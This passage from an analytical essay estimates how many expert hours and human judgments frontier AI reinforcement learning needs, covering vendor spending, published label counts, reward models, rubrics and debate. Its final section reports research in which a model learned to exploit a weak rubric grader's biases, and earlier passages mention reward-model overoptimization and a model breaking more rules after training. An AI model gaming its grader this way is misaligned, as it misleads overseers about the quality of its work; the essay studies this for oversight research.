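or 28 times as much as the computing. Their other example is SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. Its training took $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which would cost $60,000 at the same price, or 167 times as much as the computing. If expert time also costs $100 an hour, each sample gets one hour. The totals are 140,000 hours (70 person-years) for MiniMax-M1 and 600 hours for SkyRL-SQL.

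Assuming that developers spend as much on labor as on computing gives very different totals for the same models. For MiniMax-M1, $500,000 pays for 5,000 hours, or about two minutes per sample. For SkyRL-SQL, $360 pays for 3.6 hours, or 22 seconds per annotation. Nobody could write a good database problem and check the answer in 22 seconds, so the rule that Erdil and colleagues proposed for large, expensive runs can't be extended to small ones.

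Zhu and Kang assume the $100 figure and cite no source for it. They apply it only if a person labeled each sample, rather than the developer copying the answers from another model, and they note that MiniMax did not publish its labeling costs. MiniMax stressed in its report that it had carefully selected the data. If a developer selects from existing problems, the work is choosing and checking them, which would take about 2,300 hours at one minute per sample.

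At the other extreme, if every sample were a custom-made task at the prices Barber and Denain reported, the 140,000 samples would cost $28 million to $280 million, enough to pay for 280,000 to 2.8 million hours. The estimates for a single model therefore differ by a factor of more than 1,000 even though the number of samples is known.

Zhu and Kang point out that if their price were ten times too high, the data would still cost about 3 times as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. Their conclusion about relative cost can therefore hold despite a large error in the price, as long as people did write the data. An estimate of hours is more sensitive to such an error, because it changes by the same factor as the price. In either case, the hours would mostly be spent writing the data, since a program does the judging.

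### One percent of the training cost

In the comments on *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, Hilton guessed that developers would pay an alignment tax of over 1% of training costs, essentially because people don't want to die. For a run that costs $1 billion, 1% is $10 million, which buys 100,000 hours at $100 an hour.

Whether 1% of the training budget would pay for the hundredfold increase in human feedback depends on who gives the feedback. At $20 an hour, a possible wage for labelers without special qualifications, the 500,000 hours would cost $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion run. At $100 an hour for experts, they would cost $50 million, or 5%, so 1% would be enough only for runs costing $5 billion or more.

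Hilton gave the 1% as a minimum, and developers might pay much more if they thought the danger was serious. The alignment tax also includes costs such as extra computing and researchers' time, so only part of it would pay for expert feedback.

Budgets that cover several years give much larger totals. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported an OpenAI projection that its training expenses would reach nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. If that figure is cumulative, 1% of it is $4.4 billion, which buys 44 million hours at $100 an hour, or full-time work for 4,400 people over five years. A large company could employ that many if many kinds of expert can do the judging. If most of the work needed condensed matter physicists, the developer would have to hire a large part of a small field away from other jobs, which would push their pay above $170 an hour. Dividing a budget by today's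 wage therefore overstates the hours a developer can buy in any specialty where it would be a major employer.

### Hours the industry already buys

Payments to experts show how much of this labor developers have managed to buy so far. In late November 2026 Mercor reported paying out more than $4 million a day, at its average rate of $90 an hour:

$4,000,000 ÷ $90 = about 44,000 hours a day.

If it pays that much every day, the total is 16 million hours a year, or about 8,100 person-years. This is nearly twice the 8.5 million hours implied by the figures Fortune quoted.

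News reports give headcounts that can be used to check the result. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that the $4 million a day went to 30,000 contractors. Each would then work about ten hours a week, which is plausible for part-time work. Mercor's advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* asks for 10 to 20 hours a week. An earlier Financial Times profile by Staton also gave about 30,000 experts, but only $2 million a day at $95 an hour, which works out to about five hours a week each. Either the contractors now work twice as long or one of the headcounts is out of date.

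Mercor's $90 rate may be an average over contracts rather than hours. If so, and if people on cheaper contracts work longer, the average hour costs less than $90 and the company buys more hours than this calculation gives. The generalist job pays $50 to $60 an hour. At $55, $4 million a day would buy about 73,000 hours.

The hours that vendors record may also differ from the hours people work. The workers in the 凤凰网 feature used software that timed them to the second, and one screenwriter switched it off while he read instructions to appear faster. When he ran over the limit, he finished the task unpaid. The retail specialist, who had three and a half hours per task, turned the software off and asked chatbots how to change her requests so that they would fail. Working with the software off makes recorded hours too low, and using chatbots means that part of a task sold as human expertise came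 from a model.

Mercor is only one vendor. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, gives rough estimates from investors and insiders that developers spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, the vast majority of it by about five companies. If 65% of that $10 billion went to workers earning $90 an hour, it paid for 72 million hours, or 36,000 person-years. At $31 an hour, it paid for 210 million hours. Both totals are too high if some of the money bought software or existing data.

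Split among five companies, 72 million hours a year is about 14 million each, close to the 10 million in Greenblatt's example. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), citing Forbes, says the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. At the same pay and margin, that comes to 600,000 hours per company, not counting whatever they buy in China.

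Developers can therefore already buy millions of hours of expert labor. Greenblatt's figure of 10,000 hours for long texts is less than a quarter of what Mercor's contractors work in a day. Spending 1% of the cost of a $1 billion run would buy a little over two days of their work. But these totals cover a year of training for many models, and most of the hours probably go into writing tasks.

### Why most of the hours are authoring hours

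*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, describes a business built around evaluations and realistic environments in which AI agents can practice. Earlier that year, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in. Foody notes that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. To cover that work, experts in each occupation would have to write tasks and ways of scoring them.

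Much of this writing goes into rubrics for work that no program can check, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. On one project described in the 凤凰网 feature, several hundred people wrote possible user requests, an ideal answer to each, and a list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours.

Other projects need even more preparation. Lawyers, consultants or bankers act as a team at an invented company, with their own email and calendars, and produce a hundred or more documents about a piece of business, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data center market. A different team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, with new answers and criteria. This can take hundreds of hours before anyone judges an output for training.

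The generalist advertisement describes similar work, listing research questions, answers and evaluation materials among the things the contractor will create.

Some contractors do review model outputs. One worker in the feature rated a chatbot's conversations with users for tone and for how well it followed instructions, and Mercor also sells human evaluation. Authoring can include a little review, since someone who has to write a task that the model fails must look at what the model did. But some of what vendors call review is checking other people's scoring guides, which doesn't involve judging a model's output.

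Neither Mercor nor its customers publish what share of Mercor's hours goes to review. If a tenth of its 16 million hours a year were review, all its customers together would get 1.6 million review hours a year. If a third were, they would get about 5 million.

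## How many human judgments one training run uses

Spending figures show how many hours developers buy but not how many judgments those hours produce. Several papers report the number of judgments, and their counts differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Most of these papers describe models from before 2024 and judgments that needed little or no special expertise, so the counts are better evidence of how much human feedback training has used than of how much expert feedback a future model will need.

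### Published counts from 2017 to 2023

The smallest count is 900 comparisons, from which a simulated robot learned to do backflips in less than an hour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and told the system which they preferred. For Atari games, contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, taking three to five seconds over each.

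Text takes longer to compare. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, which they said took "thousands of labeler hours". If the total was 3,000 hours, each comparison took a little under three minutes. The average was similar, at about 2.3 minutes, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Labelers on that project needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, and they usually made three comparisons per passage.

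Later counts depend on the unit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the same work can be counted as 33,000 rankings or as between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, because pairs from one ranking have so much in common. This makes 33,000 the better value for N, as long as t covers reading up to nine answers.

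In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark each step in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They released 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Multiplying the number of steps by the time needed to check a whole solution would overstate the hours more than tenfold, because each solution has about 11 labels on average.

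*Llama 2* (2023) reports the largest count, 1,418,091 comparisons. For each one, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and said how strongly they preferred their choice. The count covers all the batches, so k is 1.

| Training | What people judged | Judgments | Human time |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Backflip | Pairs of short video clips | 900 | Under an hour |
| One Atari game | Pairs of short video clips | 5,500 | About 5 hours |
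| Reddit summaries | Pairs of summaries | 64,832 | Thousands of hours |
| InstructGPT | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers | 33,000 | Not given |
| Mathematics reward model | Solutions, marked step by step | 75,000 | Not given |
| Llama 2 | Pairs of answers in a dialogue | 1,418,091 | Not given |

A published count can also leave out work that people did. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers document, notes that Anthropic's early dataset kept a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest possible preference. The discarded comparisons may have been useful, since Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out low-confidence labels made their reward model worse.

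### What newer reports disclose

Recent technical reports give more detail on automatically scored tasks than on human judgments. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), one of the more detailed reports, describes an open model from the chip company NVIDIA and lists about 350,000 reinforcement learning tasks. These include 121,000 in competition mathematics and 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mainly in science and engineering. Fewer than 2,000 have the model work in a simulated office or bank. Programs or other models score the attempts, and models also generated many of the tasks. If people had judged one attempt at each task, N would have been about 350,000. The model made 16 attempts each time it was given a prompt, so judging every attempt in a single pass through the tasks would have raised N to about 5.6 million.

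NVIDIA used human preferences in a separate RLHF stage. They came from the HelpSteer3 dataset and part of a public collection of 140,000 votes on chatbot answers, which suggests a total of perhaps 100,000 preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the paper on the next model in the series, also describes RLHF as a separate stage after the automatically scored training.

Even the number of tasks depends on when they are counted. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) puts NVIDIA's training blend for Nemotron 3 Nano at 93,244 tasks, about a quarter of the 350,000. Part of the difference may be that NVIDIA dropped tasks the model could already solve every time. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), which studies a small language model, reports a similar reduction, from 200,000 candidates to 53,000. In its experiments, training only on hard examples worked better than training on everything.

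Some human-related datasets are much smaller. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a preference dataset of 2,243 prompts, most with one accepted answer and two or three rejected ones. The same project used three million examples for fine-tuning and 195,123 for preference training.

Other developers disclose much less. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the reports on five leading Chinese model families, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, show that synthetic data is central to their agent training. None of their developers released that data or explained in detail how they made it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to publish no counts of human judgments for their current models. This is a serious gap because these companies train the strongest models and buy much of the expert labor.

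### How much one judgment can teach

The older counts show how many judgments developers collected, which may be more or fewer than their models needed. Llama 2's reward models were still getting more accurate when Meta had used all 1.4 million of its comparisons, so more comparisons might have improved them further.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculates how little information a reward can carry. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

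During pre-training, the model predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, and picking one out takes about 16 bits. Once the model has learned to guess much of what comes next, each token adds only about 3 bits. As a check, Ord divided GPT-4's storage capacity, which he puts at roughly 30 trillion bits, by about 10 trillion tokens of training text and also got 3 bits per token.

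In reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. That verdict carries at most one bit for the whole episode:

- With 10,000 tokens per episode, typical of reasoning models when Ord wrote, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. Pre-training gives about 30,000 times as much.
- With a million tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for long software tasks, it gets less than 0.000001 bits per token. Pre-training gives about three million times as much.

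A pass-or-fail verdict provides a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. It averages 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because the result is easier to predict.

Ord was comparing uses of computing power, so his ratios don't translate directly into human hours, but the limit on how much information each judgment provides does carry over. If experts give 100,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, the model receives at most 100,000 bits, about as much as it would get from 33,000 tokens of ordinary text. That is too little to teach a model medicine or law. But 20 perfectly chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from a million. If the model already knows the field and the judgments only have to select among behaviors it can produce, a small N could be enough, as Hilton suggested. N has to be enormous only if the judgments must also supply the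 knowledge.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less under either method. He adds that information varies in value, since whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant but the exact wording of a hasty internet comment seldom is. Partial credit could raise the limit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

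A written demonstration may contain thousands of bits of information, and a comparison less than one. But in OpenAI's work on book summaries, comparisons took about a third as long to collect as demonstrations, so the advantage of reinforcement learning from comparisons became clearer when OpenAI plotted results against human time.

Experts can also give more information than pass or fail. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake in a solution before calling it wrong, so reporting where the mistake is takes little extra work. If the mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location adds 3.3 bits of information. In their controlled comparison, reward models trained on the locations of mistakes chose correct solutions more often than those trained only on whether each solution was correct.

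In a companion essay, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that he read this from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. It also cites an experiment in which a better algorithm more than doubled the rate of improvement. That weakens any forecast based on the early efficiency of reinforcement learning, but a pass-or-fail verdict still provides at most one bit of information.

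### Larger models and better-chosen questions

The clearest measurements of how model size trades off against labels are old. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Within that range, doubling the model size therefore improved accuracy about as much as tripling the labels. Llama 2's larger reward models also scored higher than its smaller ones when trained on the same amount of data.

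These results concern the model that predicts human preferences. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports less encouraging results for the model that learns from those predictions. Larger models gained less from RLHF, and additional data soon made little difference. This could mean that large models need few labels, which would justify a low N, but it could also mean only that the usual method wastes the extra labels.

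The scaling laws that Hilton discussed imply a limit to how much increasing model size can reduce the data needed. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to perform as well. Hilton's caution about pre-trained models applies here too, but the figure is a reason not to assume that model size alone will cut N a hundredfold.

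Choosing better questions may save more judgments. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks then predicted which answer a person would prefer in each pair, and the system asked about the pair on which their predictions varied most. For example, if the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, comparing "Positive" with "Neutral" is more informative than comparing it with "Positive sentiment", which teaches the model almost nothing. The system updated the model after every 64 choices and needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

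Those choices were simulated by a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, not made by people. The experiments trained only one size of model, with nine billion parameters. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices could achieve as much as a billion would with ordinary RLHF. That projection extends the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times as many choices as they tested, so it is much less well supported than the tenfold saving.

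Frequent updates would be difficult if judges were slow. Twenty thousand choices make about 310 batches of 64. If each choice took an expert ten hours, 64 experts working in parallel would need about a year and a half of eight-hour working days to finish, unless the developer let batches overlap.

Earlier work found smaller savings. Lightman and colleagues estimated that showing labelers convincing wrong solutions made the data 2.6 times as efficient, although the human labels were again simulated. Christiano and colleagues also chose comparisons on which their predictors disagreed, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Recent experiments that vary both model size and the number of labels are hard to find, especially ones with expert judges.

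### How the number of fields multiplies the count

All of this concerns how many judgments a model needs to learn one thing. A general model works in many fields, and a physicist's verdicts may do little for its legal writing. Suppose a model needs m judgments to learn one field on its own, there are F fields, and learning the first saves a share s of the judgments in each of the others. Then

N = m + (F − 1) × m × (1 − s).

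With 100 fields and 1,000 judgments each, the total is:

| Saving from transfer (s) | Calculation | Judgments |
|---:|---|---:|
| None | 1,000 + 99 × 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 + 99 × 500 | 50,500 |
| 90% | 1,000 + 99 × 100 | 10,900 |
| 100% | 1,000 + 99 × 0 | 1,000 |

At Greenblatt's ten hours per judgment, the total is a million hours with no transfer and 109,000 hours with a 90% saving. The last row is unrealistic even if transfer is perfect, because a developer would have to judge some outputs in each field to know that. Checking 100 outputs in each of the other 99 fields brings the total back to 10,900 judgments.

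Training on one kind of work can carry over to similar kinds. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries matched people's judgments of news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other. Lightman and colleagues used a reward model trained on mathematics to choose answers to chemistry questions, and 80.0% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 71.7% when they chose the most common answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that training only on synthetic tasks for agents improved results on three separate benchmarks of tool use.

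A more direct test comes from Surge AI, which sells expert-built training data and so has an interest in showing that it works. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained a separate copy of one model on each of five datasets. The copy trained to answer questions about PDF documents gained 8.0 percentage points on an office automation benchmark, though it had never trained with the benchmark's tools. The copy trained on tool use gained 12.7 points, so training on documents produced about 60% as much improvement.

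Training mostly transferred the ability to complete tasks. After document training, the share of office tasks in which the model broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. After tool-use training, the share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. This pattern is bad for oversight because the model gained skill in a new field without the restraint that people would want there. A developer might need fewer judgments to teach competence but still need separate ones to teach each field's rules.

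Transfer was also uneven within a single field. The copy trained on software engineering gained 5.2 points on one benchmark of software fixes but did not improve on an older one with the same setup. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that training on only one kind of task often damaged performance on others beyond recovery. NVIDIA avoided this by training on all the kinds of task at once, which requires having data for every field from the start.

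Ord expects breadth to become a bigger problem as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He suspects that this training makes models much better at what they practice and adds little elsewhere, because its rewards carry so little information. He recalls that DeepMind hoped its Atari system would use what it learned from one game in the next, but learning one game usually interfered with learning another. Language models start with far more shared knowledge than the Atari system did, and the results from Mehta and Chen show that some of it carries over. Neither observation is precise enough to give a value for s.

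### Low, middle and high values

These values are for the total number of distinct judgments in one run, so k is 1.

| | N | What it assumes | Closest evidence |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 100 fields with about 90% saved by transfer, or much better-chosen questions | Asghari and colleagues matched 200,000 simulated choices with fewer than 20,000 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 100 fields with 1,000 judgments each and no transfer | 33,000 rankings for InstructGPT, 64,832 comparisons of summaries, 75,000 mathematics solutions |
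| High | 1,000,000 | 100 fields with 10,000 judgments each and no transfer | 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 |

The middle value has the most support, because three of the published counts are within a factor of about three of it and NVIDIA's preference data is probably close. But those projects covered everyday requests, summaries or school mathematics, and nobody has shown that 1,000 judgments are enough to train a model in a demanding profession. That figure comes from Greenblatt's guess about long texts.

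Fewer than 10,000 judgments could plausibly be enough to add one skill to a model that already behaves well, which is the case Greenblatt had in mind. For a whole run covering 100 fields, that total would average fewer than 100 judgments per field, which is hardly enough to check the model's work, let alone improve it.

The high value could be too low if a developer divides work more finely. At 10,000 judgments for each of the 800 occupations that Foody mentions, the total would be eight million. Meta collected over a million judgments of short conversations for Llama 2, but there is no sign that anyone has collected a million judgments that each take an expert several hours. At ten hours each, a million judgments would take 10 million hours, well over half the hours that all of Mercor's contractors work in a year.

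## How one judgment can serve many training episodes

Even a million judgments would cover only part of a large reinforcement learning run. A run with 100,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each has 6.4 million episodes. At half an hour each, judging them all would take 3.2 million hours, or 1,600 person-years. Judging 1% of them would mean 64,000 judgments, which is fairly close to the middle value for N, and would take 32,000 hours, or 16 person-years. The other 6.3 million episodes would still have to be scored another way.

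### What sets the judged share

Common training algorithms need a score for every episode before they can update the model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each prompt 16 times and reinforced the answers that scored above the prompt's average. If experts supplied the scores, training would have to wait for them. A half-hour wait per update would add up to 300 hours over 600 updates, the run length Yang and colleagues compared, even with an expert on call for every answer.

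Experts would also cost too much. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model because direct human scoring was too expensive for systems that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and Christiano and colleagues estimated the saving at roughly a factor of 1,000. Further savings would have mattered less. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the minimum wage, so even free labels would have cut the total by only about 60%.

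The same comparison gives a rough value for the judged share, f. If computing costs c per episode, an expert costs w per hour and a judgment takes t hours, then labor and computing cost the same when

f = c / (w × t).

At $100 an hour and half an hour per judgment, each expert judgment costs $50. At Mechanize's figure of $7.50 per attempt, experts can judge 15% of attempts before their time becomes the larger cost of the run. At Greenblatt's range of $0.10 to $1 per attempt, they can judge 0.2% to 2%.

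This is only the share a developer might be willing to pay for. The share it needs depends on how well and for how long a cheaper substitute can replace the experts.

### Reward models and feedback that goes stale

A reward model lets each human judgment serve many training episodes, but it is most reliable on outputs like the ones people judged. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but people's opinion of the outputs improves only for a while, then often worsens.

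Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The early comparisons didn't cover the situations the system reached later. They conclude that people have to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

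Paul Christiano, its first author, explains the general problem in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. One set of labeled images can train many image classifiers. A developer could try the same with a question-answering system by collecting good answers from people. But training would then treat every other answer as wrong, and the system could not learn to outperform its human reviewers. Scoring the system's own answers avoids this, but the scores are specific to that system and become outdated as its answers change. An agent in a complex environment also ends up in different situations as its behavior changes. The developer may therefore need new feedback for every new model, or several times while training one.

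This is why the formula for H includes k, the number of rounds. Suppose a developer collects 64,000 judgments of the starting model's outputs and then repeats the whole collection three times as the model changes. Then k is 4, and the total rises from 32,000 hours to 128,000. Five such runs in a year would take 640,000 hours.

A developer can avoid much of this by spreading a single collection over the run, which keeps k at 1. Asghari and colleagues compared schedules using simulated choices. Collecting every choice on the starting model's answers gave the worst results. With the same total number of choices, retraining after every 25,600 or updating after every 64 did much better. Shorter gaps help more, but retraining from scratch each time takes a lot of computing, so Asghari and colleagues updated their models a little at a time.

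Later rounds can also be smaller. Christiano and colleagues requested comparisons at a rate inversely proportional to the time already spent training, so each doubling of the run's length added the same number of comparisons. If the system needed 10,000 comparisons between updates 100 and 200, it would need 10,000 more between 200 and 400, and another 10,000 between 400 and 800. Fresh feedback also seems to reduce exploitation of the reward model over time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that this exploitation tended to decrease from one round to the next, although some ways of restarting the language model often failed to undo early damage.

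Christiano's essay suggests three ways to use less feedback: training an evaluator alongside the system, asking people about the most informative cases, and also learning from data that is easier to collect. It also gives a reason to collect comparisons instead of scores, which is that reviewers become stricter as a system improves. This makes old scores misleading, but reviewers can compare two answers without a fixed standard.

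### Rubrics, written principles and tests

Tasks and rubrics stay useful longer than judgments because they describe the work rather than one model's attempt at it. If each rubric took an hour to write, 100,000 of them would take 100,000 hours, about three times the 32,000 hours needed to judge 1% of the episodes once. If the rubrics were used in five runs, that would come to 20,000 hours per run, while new judgments would take 32,000 hours each time.

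HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, is an example of this design. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote separate criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In two examples cited in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a response earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and a response loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a response meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

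OpenAI checked this grader against 60,896 grades from physicians, covering 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. At two minutes per grade, those grades would take about 2,000 hours, or one person-year. In a sample of 3,000 of them, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other (0.707 versus 0.681, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to criteria a response met and criteria it missed).

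Agnoli and colleagues then reused the physicians' work by applying the rubrics to about 3,500 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, which meant judging 41,180 criteria. They had no clinical expertise and considered grading by hand infeasible. At two minutes per criterion, physicians would have needed almost 1,400 hours.

HealthBench is a test, but developers use rubrics of the same kind for training. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians revised model-written rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. At 15 minutes per question, this would take about 1,800 hours. *ClinAlign* also turned this work into general health principles and used them to produce rubrics for other questions, so expert hours no longer have to rise with the number of tasks.

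Written principles can replace most human judgments. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares outputs using a short list of general principles, and its preferences are used to train the reward model. If the experts in each of 100 fields spent a combined 100 hours agreeing on principles, the total would be 10,000 hours, however many episodes the run had. But the grading model has to use more judgment with principles than with a rubric. A rubric can specify what dose of a drug is dangerous, while a principle may be only a general instruction to penalize unsafe advice.

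Automatic tests need no expert time per episode and don't depend on a grading model's judgment. But a model can pass an incomplete test without doing the task properly, and an expert then has to notice this and write a better test.

### Sending uncertain cases to experts

A developer can also let a model label most of the outputs and reserve experts for the ones it is unsure about. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, give a procedure that limits the resulting errors:

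1. A model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a small random sample, which shows how often the model is wrong at each level of uncertainty.
3. The procedure finds the uncertainty threshold up to which the model's labels can stand without exceeding a chosen error limit.
4. Experts label everything above the threshold.

With an error limit of 5%, the procedure keeps the whole dataset's error rate within the limit at least 95% of the time. Simpler rules don't guarantee this. When Candès and colleagues used GPT-4o to label headlines by their stance on global warming and accepted every label with a stated uncertainty below 10%, they needed 63% fewer expert labels but mislabeled 10% of the dataset.

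Their own procedure saved less:

| Labeling task | Error rate with the model alone | Expert labels saved at a 5% error limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Political bias of news articles | 38% | 14% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% |
| Stance on global warming | 25% | 28% |
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 22% | 60% |

Using GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the labels for political bias and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, but sending each article to whichever of the two was likely to be more reliable saved 42%.

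These savings are far too small to explain experts judging only 1% of episodes. Even a saving of 60% would leave them with 2.56 million of the 6.4 million episodes, or 1.28 million hours of work. Current models are much better than GPT-4o and would probably save more on the same tasks. Still, a 1% share with a 5% error limit requires a grader that is right about 95% of the time without help, and a developer with a weaker grader has to accept more errors.

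The method depends on the grader being uncertain when it is wrong. During training, a model may learn to produce outputs that the grader confidently overrates, and the procedure would not send those to an expert. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed set of items. Once the model has changed, the developer needs another expert sample to reset the threshold, which brings back k.

### Judging one disputed step

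In debate, a proposal for overseeing very capable systems, two AI models argue for opposite conclusions in front of a human judge. Debate could reduce both the time per judgment and the number of judgments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that the number of human judgments need not grow with the length of the work the judge is checking.

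The simplest version of the debate assumes that people always give the same answer to a given question. One model writes out every step of its work. A second model either accepts the work or points to a single step that it considers wrong. A person judges only that step, and the verdict decides the debate. If the work concerns a contract, the person might read only a few sentences, whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. The method is called "doubly efficient" because the honest model can win without much more computing than the work itself takes, and judging the debate takes far less computing than the work.

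The 2023 paper includes a version for real judges, who disagree with each other. In its example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The model excludes one study as clearly flawed and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree. If the opposing model objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and the first model wins if the fraction who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how strongly a small shift in people's judgments can change the final answer. If K stays constant, a longer review doesn't require more ratings.

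Even a fixed number of ratings can be huge. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of one disputed step. Those constants are meant for a mathematical proof, and a practical version would use less precise estimates. About 400 raters can estimate a fraction to within five percentage points, which would take 33 hours in total at five minutes each. That would save time only on outputs that take an expert longer than 33 hours to check in full. A single rating per dispute might be enough for training, since errors partly average out over many disputes. If the opposing model objected to 1% of the 6.4 million episodes and one expert spent five minutes on each objection, the total would be about 5,300 hours instead of 32,000.

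A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate the judge has to inspect. For a computation of s steps, the limit is about log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 for a million steps and 33 for a billion. These counts can't be converted into minutes, because a person may need a lot of background to understand even one step.

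The results depend on several assumptions:

- A person with enough time could have checked the full written argument. The 2023 paper leaves open what to do when no such argument exists.
- The debating models can predict human judgments very accurately.
- People's answers may vary at random, but the proofs do not cover questions on which people are consistently wrong.
- The debate has an honest side that is able to win. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and it develops a method that uses only one model.

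The 2026 paper goes further and assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Neither result includes a measurement of how long people take to judge real disputes, so both are weak grounds for choosing a low value of t.

### When a model learns to exploit its grader

Each of these substitutes gives training a target that differs somewhat from what experts want. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a grading model's score as a sum:

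score = true quality + bias + random noise

The bias might favor long answers, flattery, or claims that the answer is correct. Unlike noise, bias does not average out over many episodes, and a model can raise its score by learning to exploit it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this happens. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubrics. Three much more capable models then checked the results. Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

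| Grader used in training | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A check before training would have missed most of this. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader's judgments had matched the checkers' on 83% of criteria, and it had given undeserved credit on only 10%. By the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. A developer therefore can't validate a grader once on ordinary outputs and then rely on it for a whole run.

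Many of the errors were simple. The weak grader gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an unstated point as stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. The strong grader made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

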